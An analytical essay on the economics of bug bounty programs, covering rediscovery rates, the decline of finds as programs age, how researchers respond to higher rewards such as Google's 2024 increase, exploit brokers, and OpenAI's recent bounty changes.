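The rediscovery rate, the share of flaws that a second searcher finds independently, measures overlap more directly. Estimates vary a good deal. *Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) puts the rate at 12.7% across its whole data set. An earlier version reported 15% to 20% within a year, but Herr and Schneier acknowledged two mistakes in that version in *What You See Is What You Get* (2017), and the revised figures replace the earlier ones.

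The research organisation RAND estimated that only about 6% of vulnerabilities are found again by someone else within a year, according to The Hill's *Study shows hacking techniques harder to keep secret than first thought*.

| Study | Flaws | Share rediscovered |
|---|---|---|
| Herr and colleagues | Chrome, 2009–2017 | 10.8% |
| Herr and colleagues | Android, 2016–2017 | 21.9% |
| Sivagnanam and colleagues | Chromium, 2008–2021 | about 10% |
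| Atefi and colleagues | Chromium, released versions | 8.6% |
| Atefi and colleagues | Chromium, development versions | 4.3% |
| Atefi and colleagues | Firefox, released versions | 9.3% |
| Atefi and colleagues | Firefox, development versions | 12.4% |
| RAND | Flaws unknown to the vendor | about 6% within a year |

RAND studied a different kind of flaw, the zero-day, which the vendor doesn't know about. Its data set held more than 200 of them, and on average 6.9 years passed between their private discovery and public disclosure, according to Defense Daily's *RAND Study Finds Zero-Day Software Vulnerabilities Have A Lifespan of Almost Seven Years*. Flaws that stay hidden that long are probably harder to find than those in a typical bounty report. RAND's method could also miss rediscoveries, because a second finder who keeps a flaw secret leaves no public trace. Both factors would make RAND's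 rediscovery rate lower than one based on flaws in Chrome or Android that developers already knew about.

The browser figures also depend on how quickly developers repair flaws. Half of all Chromium flaws in the 2021 study had a fix within eight days, and hardly anyone could find a flaw again once it had been fixed. Sivagnanam and colleagues therefore estimated the daily chance that someone rediscovers a flaw for which Google has not yet released a fix. On their fitted curve, this chance falls from about 2% on the first day after the original report to 0.18% on the tenth and 0.016% on the hundredth. The daily chances over the first 100 days add up to about 9%.

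If all flaws were equally easy to find and people kept searching at the same pace, the daily chance would stay constant. Atefi and colleagues interpret the steep fall as a sign that people quickly rediscover a limited pool of easy flaws, while others may stay hidden for a long time. Another possible reason is that a new feature draws several researchers to the same code in the same week. Atefi and colleagues also considered whether researchers hold flaws back until a version is released, hoping for a larger reward, but found no evidence that either browser pays more for flaws in released versions.

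It is risky to use a rediscovery rate to measure how hard flaws are to find, because the rate also depends on how many people are looking and how long repairs take. In Chromium, 1,297 outsiders reported flaws in released versions and 198 in development versions. Repairs took 81 days on average in released versions and 12 in development versions. More people therefore had more time to find each flaw in released versions, but the rediscovery rate there was only twice as high. Atefi and colleagues conclude that flaws in development versions are easier to find.

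### Why low overlap favours a bigger crowd

Suppose two groups of researchers, equal in size, search a program at the same time but independently, and each finds 100 flaws. If ten flaws appear on both lists, the groups have found 190 in total, so doubling the number of researchers has added 90%. If 80 appear on both lists, they have found 120, and the second group has added only 20%. Fitting a power law of flaws found against number of researchers to this doubling gives an exponent of 0.93 in the first case and 0.26 in the second.

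A rediscovery rate near 10% seems to put browsers close to the favourable case. It implies that if a typical researcher had not taken part, others would have reported only about one in ten of that researcher's finds before they were repaired. But the rate is a lower bound on the overlap, because a repair ends the chance for others to find that flaw, and researchers may not report a flaw they think someone else already has. Without repairs, others might eventually have found many of the other nine.

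Browsers are also unusually large and complicated targets. Bugcrowd's public programs up to 2015 received about two duplicates for every valid report. Not all of these duplicates were rediscoveries of valid flaws, so the figure isn't a rediscovery rate. But overlap on ordinary websites may well be far greater than in Chromium, which had 3,905 duplicates for 21,453 original reports. A company with a small website has less reason than a browser maker to expect that its next hundred researchers will find anything new.

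Low overlap also means that an attacker may find flaws that no researcher has reported. *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow* argues that if half of the people searching a system are attackers, there is a roughly even chance that an attacker will be the first to find any given flaw. A program must therefore attract many more researchers than there are attackers. This assumes that both groups are equally skilled and put in similar effort, which none of these studies measured.

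### The case for paying a few experts

Trail of Bits argues that if a small group does most of the valuable work, companies should hire such people as consultants instead. A company can then set the terms of their work and avoid the many trivial and duplicate reports that a public program attracts. According to the essay, only 4% to 5% of the reports to the public programs of Google, Facebook and GitHub qualified for payment. Trail of Bits sells security reviews, so it has a commercial interest in this conclusion.

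The essay also questions whether bounties pay enough to keep the best people. Facebook's seven most productive participants averaged 0.87 finds a month and $34,255 a year. The top six on HackerOne averaged 1.17 finds a month and $16,544 a year. Ellis and colleagues suggest keeping talented researchers with invite-only programs, rewards that rise with each valid report, and grants that pay even if they find nothing. Trail of Bits replies that this is similar to hiring a consulting firm, and that newcomers can't earn an invitation if they have no way to build a reputation.

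For companies, however, these low earnings are an argument for bounties. The top group at Facebook earned about $3,300 per find and the one on HackerOne about $1,200, and the companies paid nothing for the hours in which these people found nothing. The security company Sophos reports in *Bug bounties in the Mythos era* that it has paid $599,695 for 1,343 flaws, or about $447 each. According to Laszka and colleagues, an early study of the Chrome and Firefox programs by Finifter, Akhawe and Wagner (2013) also suggested that bounties find flaws more cheaply than full-time security researchers do.

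These comparisons leave out the cost of checking reports. Sophos received 7,091 submissions, more than five for every flaw it paid for, and its staff also had to deal with the ones that earned no payment. The averages also mix minor flaws with serious ones. A consultant who costs $20,000 and finds one critical flaw may be better value than a crowd that finds 45 minor ones for the same money.

Maillart and colleagues instead argue that companies would hire a few talented people if that were enough. They conclude from the spread of bounty programs that internal teams and consultants are probably insufficient. This argument is weak because companies may have other reasons to run a program. For example, Atefi and colleagues point out that a bounty also advertises a company's commitment to security.

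A stronger reason to use a crowd is that a company can't easily tell in advance which experts it needs. In the code-review experiment by Edmundson and colleagues, different people missed different flaws. Someone who tops the rankings on other companies' programs may have the wrong speciality for this company's. In a public program, people can volunteer skills the company wouldn't have thought to look for.

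Consultants can examine code that bounty researchers find too dull or difficult to be worth the risk. They also work far more hours per person. Ten experts working 40 hours a week search for as long as 133 people who each spend three hours a week, so counting heads greatly overstates how much searching a part-time crowd does. Whether the 133 find more depends on how different they are from one another and how much of their time they spend learning a system that the ten already know.

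## How finds fall off as a program ages

The easiest thing to observe about an ageing bug bounty program is the number of flaws people report each week. Maillart and colleagues plotted this number for the 35 public HackerOne programs in their data. They counted time from the first bounty, put the programs on a common scale and took the median. Most programs had a burst of finds within weeks of launch, followed by a long decline that roughly fits a power law:

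flaws found per week = *a* × (weeks since launch)^−0.40

By week 52 the weekly rate is about a fifth of what it was in week 1. The exponent has a standard error of 0.04, so the range within two standard errors is 15% to 28%. If a program followed the curve exactly and received ten valid reports in its first week, its record would look like this:

| Week | Flaws found that week | Total so far |
|---|---|---|
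| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 10 | 4.0 | 57 |
| 52 | 2.1 | 168 |
| 104 | 1.6 | 260 |
| 208 | 1.2 | 399 |

The total number of flaws found grows roughly as time to the power 0.60, so doubling the elapsed time multiplies it by about 1.5. The second year adds 92 flaws to the first year's 168.

The fitted curve probably understates the initial burst of finds. Maillart and colleagues write that most discoveries came during the launch peak, but the curve puts only 18% of the first year's finds in the first four weeks. Some programs must therefore have started much faster than the curve implies. Others did not follow it at all. Twitter received reports at an almost constant rate, and reports to the Russian social network VKontakte peaked months after launch. The researchers suggest marketing, media attention or changes to the program as possible reasons, but they had no information to test them.

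Walshe and Simpson plotted cumulative reports for six HackerOne programs and concluded that, after an early spike, most programs go on receiving reports at a fairly constant rate. Four of the six (Airbnb, Sony, Coinbase and PayPal) started fast and then slowed. A fairly constant rate is close to the later years of the −0.40 curve, where the weekly rate falls by only 15% between the end of the second year and the end of the third. A drop that small would be hard to see on a cumulative plot.

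Walshe and Simpson also expect a program to settle at about 156 valid reports a year. That figure is too high for a typical older program because it is an average that includes the launch period, when a program can receive up to 20 valid reports a day. The delivery company Postmates paid for 75 flaws within a week of launch, nearly half of the 156 expected in a year.

### Why a researcher moves on

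Maillart and colleagues attribute the decline partly to researchers switching to other programs as their expected payoff falls. They calculate this payoff by multiplying the chance that a researcher reaches a *k*-th find by the total reward earned by then, first for a single program and then for all programs together.

| | Within one program | Across all programs |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of reaching the *k*-th find | *k*^−1.85 | *k*^−1.05 |
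| Total reward by then | *k*^1.40 | *k*^1.24 |
| Expected payoff | *k*^−0.45 | *k*^0.19 |
| Payoff at the tenth find, if the first is 1 | 0.35 | 1.55 |

Within one program, only 1.4% as many researchers reach a tenth find as reach a first. Those researchers have earned about 25 times as much as they had after one find, since later finds tend to pay more, but this doesn't make up for the low chance of getting that far. When finds are counted across all programs, 9% as many researchers reach a tenth find as a first, and they have earned about 17 times as much, so the expected payoff rises slightly.

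Researchers therefore gain by spreading their work across programs, and a newly launched program is the obvious place to go because fewer rivals have already reported its easy flaws. If many researchers reason this way, they move together from each launch to the next. Reports to each program would then surge and decline even if the older programs still had plenty of flaws.

But the falling payoff describes the prospects of someone who has not started on a program yet, so these exponents are a poor guide to what an established researcher should do. On the fitted curve, about 28% of people with one find in a program go on to a second, while about 84% of those with ten go on to an eleventh. People who reach ten are probably unusually skilled or committed to that program, so the higher rate doesn't mean that flaws get easier to find. For them the next find is quite likely, and moving to another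 program would mean giving up what they know about the system.

The calculation also leaves out the effort of searching, because Maillart and colleagues had no data on it. A researcher who moves to a new program has to spend time learning how its software works. With an exponent of only 0.19, a modest amount of extra time could cancel the advantage of moving.

### Do new programs draw reports away from old ones?

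If researchers leave for new programs, older programs should receive fewer reports when many new ones open. Maillart and colleagues tested this with their regression on 1,212 monthly report counts, which adjusts for each program's age, average bounty and web traffic. In four versions, each additional program launched in a month was associated with 1.2 to 2.3 fewer reports to an existing program, and all four results were statistically significant.

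The figure of 2.3 comes from a version in which the effect depends on the older program's age, and it applies to a program that has only just opened. In the same version, a year-old program loses about 1.0 report, and the loss disappears at about 22 months. Maillart and colleagues had expected older programs to lose more. A likely reason they lose less is that they receive fewer reports to begin with.

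The evidence is also weaker than 1,212 observations would suggest, because every program in a given month faces the same number of launches. HackerOne's platform only opened in late 2013, so the regression compares a few dozen months at most. If researchers happened to be busy for unrelated reasons in two or three months with many launches, all the older programs would show a drop at once.

Sridhar and Ng (2021), in *Hacking for good*, used HackerOne's internal records and reached a different conclusion. They had more than 3,800 monthly counts from August 2014 to January 2020, covering programs that started as private, including ones that stayed private. A simple regression gave a statistically significant loss of 0.038 valid reports per new program. Their preferred methods gave larger losses, of 0.067 and 0.148, but these estimates were too uncertain to differ significantly from zero. They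 concluded that there was no evidence that new programs reduce reports to existing ones, and suggested that HackerOne had recruited enough extra researchers, and persuaded them to spend enough extra time, to keep up with demand.

The preferred methods try to account for reverse causality. Companies may join HackerOne because existing programs are receiving many reports, in which case the reports cause the launches. Sridhar and Ng criticise the earlier regression for ignoring this. They needed something that leads companies to join but has no other effect on reports, and chose the number of data breaches made public in the United States over the previous nine months. News of breaches may lead a board to pay for a bug bounty program. But it might also lead existing clients to open more of their systems to researchers, which would affect reports directly and make the method invalid.

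This criticism doesn't support the view that new programs are harmless. If busy months attract new companies, launches and reports will tend to rise together, and a simple regression will understate the harm from competition. The estimates in *Hacking for good* move in the direction this predicts but are too imprecise to confirm it.

The two sets of results are also hard to compare launch for launch, because Sridhar and Ng counted all new programs on the platform, including private ones that most researchers couldn't join, while Maillart and colleagues counted only public launches. A typical private launch should draw fewer people away from any given program than a public one. Sridhar and Ng point out that private programs may also keep a more stable group of researchers. Small effects can still add up. If 20 programs opened in a month, a figure invented for illustration, each existing program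 would lose about three reports at a loss of 0.148 per launch, when the median program in their data received four. The effect was not significant, meaning that the data can't distinguish a serious loss from none. One of the two authors also worked at HackerOne, which has an interest in showing that its growth doesn't hurt existing customers.

Wang and colleagues found that only a handful of researchers switched between Google's separate bounty programs, and that those who did contributed a negligible share of the finds. They think few switched because the programs cover different kinds of software. Switching is presumably easier between two shopping websites on HackerOne than between Google's open-source code and its cloud services.

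### How much age itself matters

Sridhar and Ng compared each program with itself over time and found a clear effect of age. A program received 0.128 fewer valid reports a month for each month it aged. A program at the 75th percentile of age received 2.56 fewer reports a month than one at the 25th, a large drop when the median is four. This linear decline can't continue indefinitely, because it would take a program from four reports a month to none in about 31 months, and old programs still receive valid reports.

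The effect was small and not significant in comparisons between different programs. Companies that joined HackerOne early differ from those that joined later, and some of these differences may hide the decline. But when comparing a program with itself over time, its age and the calendar date advance together, so the estimate also includes the effects of anything that changed across the whole platform during those years.

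Sridhar and Ng also could not measure how many systems each program had in scope. If companies add systems as their programs mature, finds on the original systems fall faster than 0.128 a month.

### Depletion, departure and replenishment

The number of flaws found through a bounty program can fall for three reasons. Researchers may have found most of the flaws they are able to find, they may have left or cut their hours, or developers may be adding fewer new flaws than before.

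New flaws can also keep the number of finds steady. Suppose a website starts with 100 equally easy flaws, researchers find a fifth of the remaining ones each month, and new code adds four a month. Researchers find 20 flaws in the first month and about five in the twelfth. The count then settles at four a month, with 20 flaws in the website at the start of each month. From then on, the number of finds depends only on how many flaws the developers add.

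If half the researchers now leave, the monthly count drops to two. Undiscovered flaws then build up to 40, when the remaining researchers again find four a month. The report count has fully recovered, but the website has twice as many flaws as before. Walshe and Simpson observed a similar early spike and steady later rate, so the steady rate could easily mean that researchers are keeping pace with new code. It could also come from a large stock of rare flaws that barely shrinks. We can't tell which from their data, which lack search hours and the history of the code.

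With better records, one could look for the following patterns:

| Cause of the falling count | Hours searched | Finds per hour | Code in which finds occur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depletion | Steady | Falling | Increasingly new |
| Departure | Falling | Steady at first | Same mix as before |
| Slower replenishment | Steady | Falling | Increasingly old |

Even these patterns can mislead. If the best researchers leave first, finds per hour will fall although the flaws are still there, and the program will appear to be running out of flaws.

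### What happens when new people arrive

The most useful evidence on departure comes from private programs that open to the public, because the crowd changes suddenly while the software stays much the same. *Platform Openness* (Zrahia, Markovich and Kretschmer, 2025) compared 86 such programs on Bugcrowd with 2,197 that stayed private, using records from 2012 to mid-2021. On average, opening a program brought about 23 more submissions a week, which alerted the company to six new flaws. Ten new researchers joined each week, and duplicates rose by seven.

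The invited researchers had evidently not found all the flaws, so a slowdown in a private program can't be a sign that the software is nearly clean, at least in these 86 cases. It is less clear whether the researchers had stopped looking or had found everything their skills allowed, and newcomers would help in either case.

The boost was also short. In the average program, finds returned to their earlier trend after three or four weeks, much as the burst at an ordinary launch fades. Either the newcomers quickly took the easy flaws that the invited group had missed, or they lost interest and went elsewhere.

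Programs that opened to the public later gained more from it. On the fitted line, opening after 10 weeks adds about 3.4 new flaws a week, and opening after 100 weeks adds about 7.4. New code may have built up while the invited researchers paid less attention. But Bugcrowd was also growing, so programs that waited may have opened to a larger public. Companies also chose when to open, and some may have advertised or widened the scope at the same time.

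Zrahia and colleagues also found that the share of submissions describing a new flaw fell with age in public programs. In private programs it stayed almost level, even as the number of submissions declined. This doesn't settle whether submissions declined because researchers left or because flaws became harder to find. People searching a depleted system should submit more duplicates and mistakes, so the level share is some evidence that researchers left. But private programs select experienced researchers, who may well submit nothing when they find nothing, so their success rate per submission could stay level even if their success rate per hour fell sharply.

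### Tracing flaws to the code that introduced them

Replenishment is easier to study in open-source software, because anyone can look up when developers wrote each line. In *Milk or Wine*, Ozment and Schechter did this for fifteen versions of OpenBSD, a security-focused operating system, released over seven and a half years. They found that 62% of the reported vulnerabilities were already present when the study period began. Code that had not changed since then made up 61% of the latest version, so old code had roughly its proportional share of the flaws. They also found strong statistical evidence that the rate of reports of these old vulnerabilities fell over time, which suggests that the old stock was being depleted.

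In *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, Shi, Zou and colleagues extended the work to 22 years of OpenBSD, with 263 vulnerabilities, and nine years of Firefox, with 1,630. They traced the lines changed by each repair back to the release that introduced them. If the lines came from several releases, they calculated the result for both the earliest and the latest. Both products became more secure with time, but today's developers did not necessarily write safer code than their predecessors. The improvement must then come largely from removing old flaws, while new code continues to add more.

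*Software Security Economics* tested the prediction that vulnerability fixes become less frequent as diminishing returns set in, and found no evidence for it in three software systems. The time between fixes did tend to increase, but only very roughly. In a system that changes quickly, new flaws could hide the depletion of old ones in the totals.

Outsiders can't inspect the code of the private websites that most bug bounty programs cover, so tracing flaws to the age of the code hasn't shown whether finds decline because flaws run out or because researchers leave. A company could record the age of the code behind each valid report to learn whether its researchers were still finding old flaws or only checking the latest release. It would also need records of search time to measure how much less researchers were searching. A more direct test would be to invite a random selection of new researchers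 to some of its older systems, without changing the scope or the rewards. If they found many flaws in old code, depletion alone could not explain the earlier decline.

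## What larger rewards buy

If researchers have left an ageing program, the company can try to win them back by paying more. Bounty records are a poor guide to whether this works, because companies don't change their rewards at random. According to Sridhar and Ng, HackerOne has found that payments rise as programs age, which is also when the easy flaws run out. Suppose a company pays $500 per flaw in its first year and receives ten valid reports a month. By the third year the same reward would bring in only four, so the company raises it to $1,000 and gets five. That is 25% more than it would have received without the raise, but its records show reports falling by half after the reward doubled.

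Comparing different companies can mislead in the opposite direction. A famous company can afford generous bounties, and it also attracts researchers who want its name on their CV, so the effect of its fame looks like an effect of its pay. Payments also depend on what people find. A month whose only report is critical has a high average payment and few reports, even if the price list hasn't changed for years.

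### A weak response on HackerOne

Sridhar and Ng made the first academic estimate of how strongly researchers respond to pay, using the same HackerOne records in which they looked for competition between programs. When they looked for competition, they used data breaches as a stand-in for new programs. Economists call such a stand-in an instrumental variable. They did something similar with repair times. A company takes longer to repair flaws when it receives many valid reports, so they used its repair time from three months earlier instead of its current one.

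They had no instrument for the bounty itself, so they estimated its effect either by comparing programs with one another, adjusting for factors such as the program's age and the company's revenue, industry and Twitter following, or by comparing each program with itself over time. A doubling of the median bounty was associated with about 0.55 more valid reports a month in the first comparison and about 0.47 more in the second. The median program received four valid reports a month, so the elasticity is between 0.1 and 0.2.

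The result depends on the form of the equation. When Sridhar and Ng also ran it with the bounty in dollars instead of its logarithm, an extra $100 was associated with about 0.1 more reports a month between programs. Within a program, it was associated with only 0.03 more, which they could not distinguish from zero.

They think they probably underestimated the elasticity because they could not adjust for severity. They still conclude that researchers search mostly for reasons other than money, such as experience and reputation, so companies with small budgets can still benefit from a program.

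A low elasticity can come from researchers who don't care much about money or from flaws that are hard to find. Higher pay might lead researchers to double their hours, for example, but the extra hours might turn up only 15% more flaws. Monthly counts of valid reports don't distinguish between the two explanations.

### Google's price rise of July 2024

A sudden change in rewards is better evidence of their effect than a gradual one. In July 2024 Google raised the rewards in its main bug bounty program, after hardly changing them since 2013. The top reward, for flaws that let an attacker run code on Google's servers, went from $31,337 to $101,010. Rewards in the lowest tier stayed the same.

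Wang and colleagues compared the 18 months before the change with the six months from July to December 2024, using 957 flaws from 487 researchers. Their comparison group was another 367 flaws from 199 researchers in two Google programs that kept their old rewards, one for abuse of Google's services and one for its open-source software. They left out flaws that came from grants and in-person events, which often target top researchers.

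| Flaws | Per month before | Per month after | Average payment before | Average payment after | Elasticity (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All, program with higher rewards | 35.4 | 48.3 | $1,507 | $4,175 | 0.206 (0.088 to 0.451) |
| Top tier only | 0.33 | 3.33 | $7,417 | $16,626 | 7.24 (2.20 to 32.44) |
| Exceptional merit only | 1.50 | 5.66 | $5,064 | $11,567 | 2.16 (0.70 to 9.00) |
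| All, programs with unchanged rewards | 14.9 | 16.5 | $1,783 | $3,142 | 0.142 (−0.698 to 1.803) |

In the program with higher rewards, the number of flaws rose by 37% and the average payment by 177%. This gives an elasticity of 0.206, close to the HackerOne estimate, although the two studies used different methods and very different companies. Wang and colleagues infer that doubling payments would bring in about 20% more flaws. With changes this large, the estimate depends a little on the formula. A power law through the same two points has an exponent of 0.31, which implies 24% more flaws from doubling payments.

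It is less certain that the rewards caused the increase. The before-and-after difference is 12.9 flaws a month (95% interval 3.9 to 22.0), but it includes the effect of anything else that changed in the second half of 2024. Wang and colleagues therefore also used a regression discontinuity test, which fits one trend line to the months before the change and another to the months after it, and measures the jump between them in July 2024. The jump was 13.1 flaws a month, almost the same as the simple difference, but its interval ran from −2.5 to 28.6, so the data are compatible with no jump. A test for a steeper trend after July was not significant either. Another test did find that two separate lines fit the data better than one, but it doesn't identify the cause.

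Wang and colleagues point out that flaws can take months to find, so even a strong response to the new rewards might not produce a jump in July. They also had only six months of data after the change. Both are good reasons not to treat the failed test as evidence against an effect. But the later an increase comes, the more other events could explain it.

One such event came in October 2024, when Google split off its cloud products into their own bug bounty program, with similarly high rewards. The study counts the two programs as one, so publicity for the launch could have added to the total. The evidence that higher rewards brought in more flaws overall depends heavily on Cloud, which accounted for about 40% of the program's flaws before the split. When Wang and colleagues removed all Cloud flaws, leaving 500 flaws from 266 researchers, the overall increase disappeared, though top-tier flaws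 and reports of exceptional merit still rose significantly. A large grant in December may have hidden an increase in this smaller set, because it drew top researchers away from their regular work and the study excludes what they found under the grant.

The average payment rose by 76% even in the programs that kept their posted rewards the same. Average payments evidently also depend on other things, such as which flaws people report and how reviewers judge them. These programs received reports of only about 100 flaws after July, so a few large payments could account for much of the rise.

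If the main program would have seen the same changes without its new price list, the new rewards explain less of the increase in its payments than was assumed in calculating the elasticity. Its payments would have reached about $2,655 anyway, and its monthly flaws about 39. The actual payments and flaws were 57% and 23% higher than these estimates, which gives an elasticity of about 0.4. This correction is rough, but it shows that the elasticity could easily be twice the headline figure and still be well below 1.

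### The tenfold rise in top-tier flaws

The response to larger rewards looks very large in the top tier, which covers flaws in Google's most sensitive domains or with global impact. On the study's figures, these reports rose tenfold, though Help Net Security's *How to get better results from bug bounty programs without wasting money* (2025) describes them as tripling.

They rose from 0.33 a month, which is six flaws in 18 months, to 3.33 a month, which is 20 flaws in six months. If researchers had found three more flaws in the earlier period, the elasticity would have been about 4.6 instead of 7.24. The formula also exaggerates large increases from a small base, and a power law through the same points has an exponent of 2.9. Chance alone is very unlikely to explain the increase, and here the discontinuity test did find a significant jump. But the size of the elasticity is close to guesswork,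 as the interval of 2.20 to 32.44 suggests.

Google also redefined the tiers in its reward table in July 2024. The top tier used to cover applications that could let someone take over a Google account, and now covers the most sensitive domains or flaws with global impact. If reviewers assigned tiers differently under the new table, relabelling could explain part of the increase. The share of flaws in ordinary Google applications, two tiers below the top, fell from about 29% to 14%, which would fit either relabelling or researchers moving to better-paid targets.

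Reviewers record the severity of an attack separately from the tier of the system attacked, and severity changed much less. The elasticity for flaws of high severity or above was 0.26, with an interval of 0.08 to 0.65, almost the same as the figure for all flaws. Researchers therefore seem to have moved towards more important systems without finding a much larger share of dangerous flaws. This is still a good result for a company mainly worried about its most sensitive systems.

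Reports of exceptional merit had an elasticity of 2.16, but the interval includes values below 1. Reviewers give this label to reports of exceptional quality, and Google also adjusts payments for quality. With more money at stake, researchers may have put more work into writing up flaws they would have reported anyway. That would save Google's engineers time without uncovering better flaws.

### What each extra flaw cost

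A company that raises its rewards also pays more for the flaws it would have received at the old price. If the elasticity compares the percentage changes in flaws and payments, as in Google's case, then:

cost per extra flaw = new average payment + (old average payment ÷ elasticity)

For Google, each extra flaw cost $4,175 + $1,507 ÷ 0.206, or about $11,500. The totals give the same answer. Monthly spending rose from about $53,000 to $202,000, an increase of about $148,000 for 13 more flaws. About $94,000 of the increase went to higher rewards for the first 35 flaws, and the other $54,000 paid for the 13 extra ones.

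The same formula gives a much lower figure for a typical HackerOne program, which pays a median of $367 per flaw. If the program doubled its payments and received 0.55 more reports a month, each extra report would cost about $3,400, more than nine times what it pays now.

The figure of $11,500 is crude because Google was buying more valuable flaws after July, as well as more of them. Each month it received three more top-tier flaws, at about $17,600 per extra flaw, and ten more of all other kinds, at about $9,600 each. Top-tier flaws account for more than a third of the extra spending.

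Uncertainty about the number of extra flaws affects the cost per extra flaw even more. If the new rewards brought in only 3.9 more flaws a month, the lower end of the interval, each one cost about $28,600; at 22, the upper end, each cost about $8,500. If the total didn't rise at all, as in the data without Cloud, there is no cost per extra flaw to calculate, and Google's money bought only a better mix of flaws. These figures exclude the cost of checking reports.

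Raising rewards only for rare, serious flaws avoids most of the waste, because an across-the-board increase costs most for the kinds of flaw that are already reported often. Google had been receiving one top-tier flaw every three months, so paying more for the flaws it would have received anyway cost it only about $3,000 a month. A company can therefore afford to pay generously for the kinds of flaw it most fears and rarely receives. Ottilia Westerlund of the bounty platform Intigriti gave Help Net Security similar advice, suggesting that companies identify their worst-case flaw and attach a large bonus to it.

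### Who responded

Google's higher rewards could have worked by getting its existing researchers to do more or by attracting new ones. Wang and colleagues distinguished between these by checking whether each person had submitted a report before the change. Their records start in 2018, so a few of the researchers counted as new may have submitted reports before then.

Veterans found fewer flaws in total after July 2024. Some decline is normal because people are always leaving, and this drop was not unusual compared with earlier six-month periods. But veterans found more top-tier flaws and wrote more reports of exceptional merit. They seem to have shifted their effort to the targets that now paid best.

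Newcomers accounted for most of the growth in the total. They found a larger share of the flaws than in the previous six months or the same months of 2023. But the number of people submitting their first report each month did not rise noticeably, and the number who found a flaw within six months grew only a little. The increase came from a small group of newcomers who each found many flaws. Because most new researchers never find anything that Google accepts, a few productive people can change the total substantially.

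This makes the result more fragile than one would expect from 290 flaws in six months. The flaws are not independent if the same few people found many of them, and two or three prolific researchers might have joined that autumn anyway. Wang and colleagues calculated their interval for the elasticity by resampling individual flaws, not researchers, so it probably understates the uncertainty from which researchers happened to join.

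The pattern fits what HackerOne's program managers told Sridhar and Ng. In their experience, beginners want exposure and care little about price, while the best researchers have many options and respond more to price. HackerOne's then chief executive, Mårten Mickos, was less worried that rich companies would take all the talent. He said researchers need at least two or three years to earn a strong reputation, and smaller companies can benefit from their work in the meantime.

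Introducing payments may have a different effect from increasing them. When Google first offered money, most of the people who reported flaws had never reported one to Google before, according to a Google manager quoted in ITPro's *Google bug bounty hunters make $410,000*. By 2024 anyone interested in bounties presumably knew that Google paid them, so there were fewer new people to attract with higher payments.

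The numbers of finds and newcomers kept growing in 2025. Top-tier flaws and reports of exceptional merit tapered off later in the year, perhaps because researchers had already found many of the easier ones. If so, the tenfold increase was partly a one-time gain, and the higher rewards now buy fewer such flaws per month. But AI tools for finding flaws spread during the same year, and Google added AI products to one of its comparison programs, so Wang and colleagues don't attribute the 2025 figures to the reward change.

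### A model of how much to pay

Companies also have to consider what attackers stand to gain. Gal-Or, Hydari and Telang (2024), in *Merchants of Vulnerabilities*, model a race in which researchers and attackers look for the same severe flaw. If a researcher finds it first, the company pays a bounty. If an attacker finds it first, the company suffers a breach. The company announces its bounty in advance, and everyone then decides how hard to search:

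researcher's effort = *K* × (bounty + reputation) ÷ (*N* × researcher's cost of effort)

attacker's effort = *K* × illicit gain ÷ (*N* × attacker's cost of effort)

*K* is the chance that the software still contains a severe flaw when the company releases it, and *N* is the total number of researchers and attackers searching for one. "Reputation" is the value a researcher places on being recognized for a find. Effort falls as *N* rises, because each person is less likely to find the flaw first.

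Under these formulas, the elasticities could be low because researchers also value recognition, which doesn't grow with the bounty. If a researcher values the recognition at $4,000 and the bounty is $1,000, doubling the bounty raises the total reward from $5,000 to $6,000, so effort rises by only 20%. The larger the bounty is compared with the recognition, the closer effort comes to rising in proportion to the bounty.

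In the model, extra effort on the same targets can't explain an elasticity well above 1, such as the one for Google's top tier. Two other mechanisms in the model might. First, expert researchers ignore minor flaws once severe ones pay enough more, so a reward increase that crosses this threshold can shift a lot of effort at once. Second, in an extended version of the model, higher bounties also attract more skilled people. Both mechanisms resemble what happened at Google, though Wang and colleagues did not test the model.

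In the model, the best bounty for a severe flaw rises when attackers expect to gain more, or when their costs fall faster than researchers' costs. Gal-Or and colleagues find that a company running a private program should invite fewer experts than it expects attackers. In *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow*, Maillart and colleagues instead advise having many more researchers than attackers. The advice differs partly because a company in the model can pay a smaller group to search harder, whereas Maillart and colleagues assume similar effort from everyone.

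The original model leaves out the cost of reading worthless reports. *Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era* (Oyama, Kamba and Ota, 2026) adds this cost by assuming that the flow of reports grows with researchers' total effort. A higher bounty then increases both what the company pays researchers and what it spends on checking reports.

### Competing with exploit brokers

Companies called exploit brokers buy flaws to resell to people who want to use them, and often pay far more than the software's developer does. Aite-Novarica's *The Bug Bounty Hunter and the New Zero-Day Exploit Economy* describes how Crowdfense, a broker based in the United Arab Emirates, offered up to $3 million for flaws in the major phone and computer operating systems. Crowdfense said it would sell the flaws to government agencies and would not tell the manufacturers about them.

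Wang and colleagues note that brokers' offers tend to be orders of magnitude higher than bounties but cover a much narrower selection of flaws. A researcher who finds a way to read other customers' invoices on a shopping site, for example, has no broker to sell it to. A company therefore doesn't have to match brokers' prices for most of the flaws reported to a typical program, though it may have to come closer for the rare flaws that governments want. Criminals are also buyers, and Oyama and colleagues cite Allodi's finding that prices for attack tools on underground markets are comparable to or higher than legitimate bounties.

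It is unclear how many researchers would sell to such buyers. Gal-Or and colleagues assume that nobody changes sides, so in their model the illicit market only makes attackers search harder. Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief, suspects that some researchers compare offers. Stolen bank details are easier to sell than social media logins, so if he is right, financial companies should receive fewer reports.

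Sridhar and Ng found that financial companies received about 2.3 fewer valid reports a month than companies outside the finance, retail, medical and government sectors. This is a large gap, since the median program receives four a month, but it is weak evidence that researchers sell their findings elsewhere. Banks may have fewer flaws to find, because they have more to lose from a breach and face stricter rules.

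### The recent round of price rises

OpenAI soon followed Google, announcing changes to its own program in March 2025 in *Security on the Path to AGI* (2025). Its maximum bounty rose from $20,000 to $100,000, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Offering $100K Bounties for Critical Vulnerabilities*. These rewards are for ordinary security flaws in its software, not for jailbreaks, which have separate reward schedules.

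OpenAI raised its rewards again in November 2026, this time mostly for flaws below the top tier. *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the midpoints of its reward ranges for medium, high and critical flaws more than quadrupled on average. Critical flaws in core products such as ChatGPT now earn a base bounty of up to $30,000. The base maximum for exceptional finds stayed at $100,000, but bonuses for well-documented reports and returning researchers can bring the total to $172,000. OpenAI also plans separate bonus pools for testing newly launched features.

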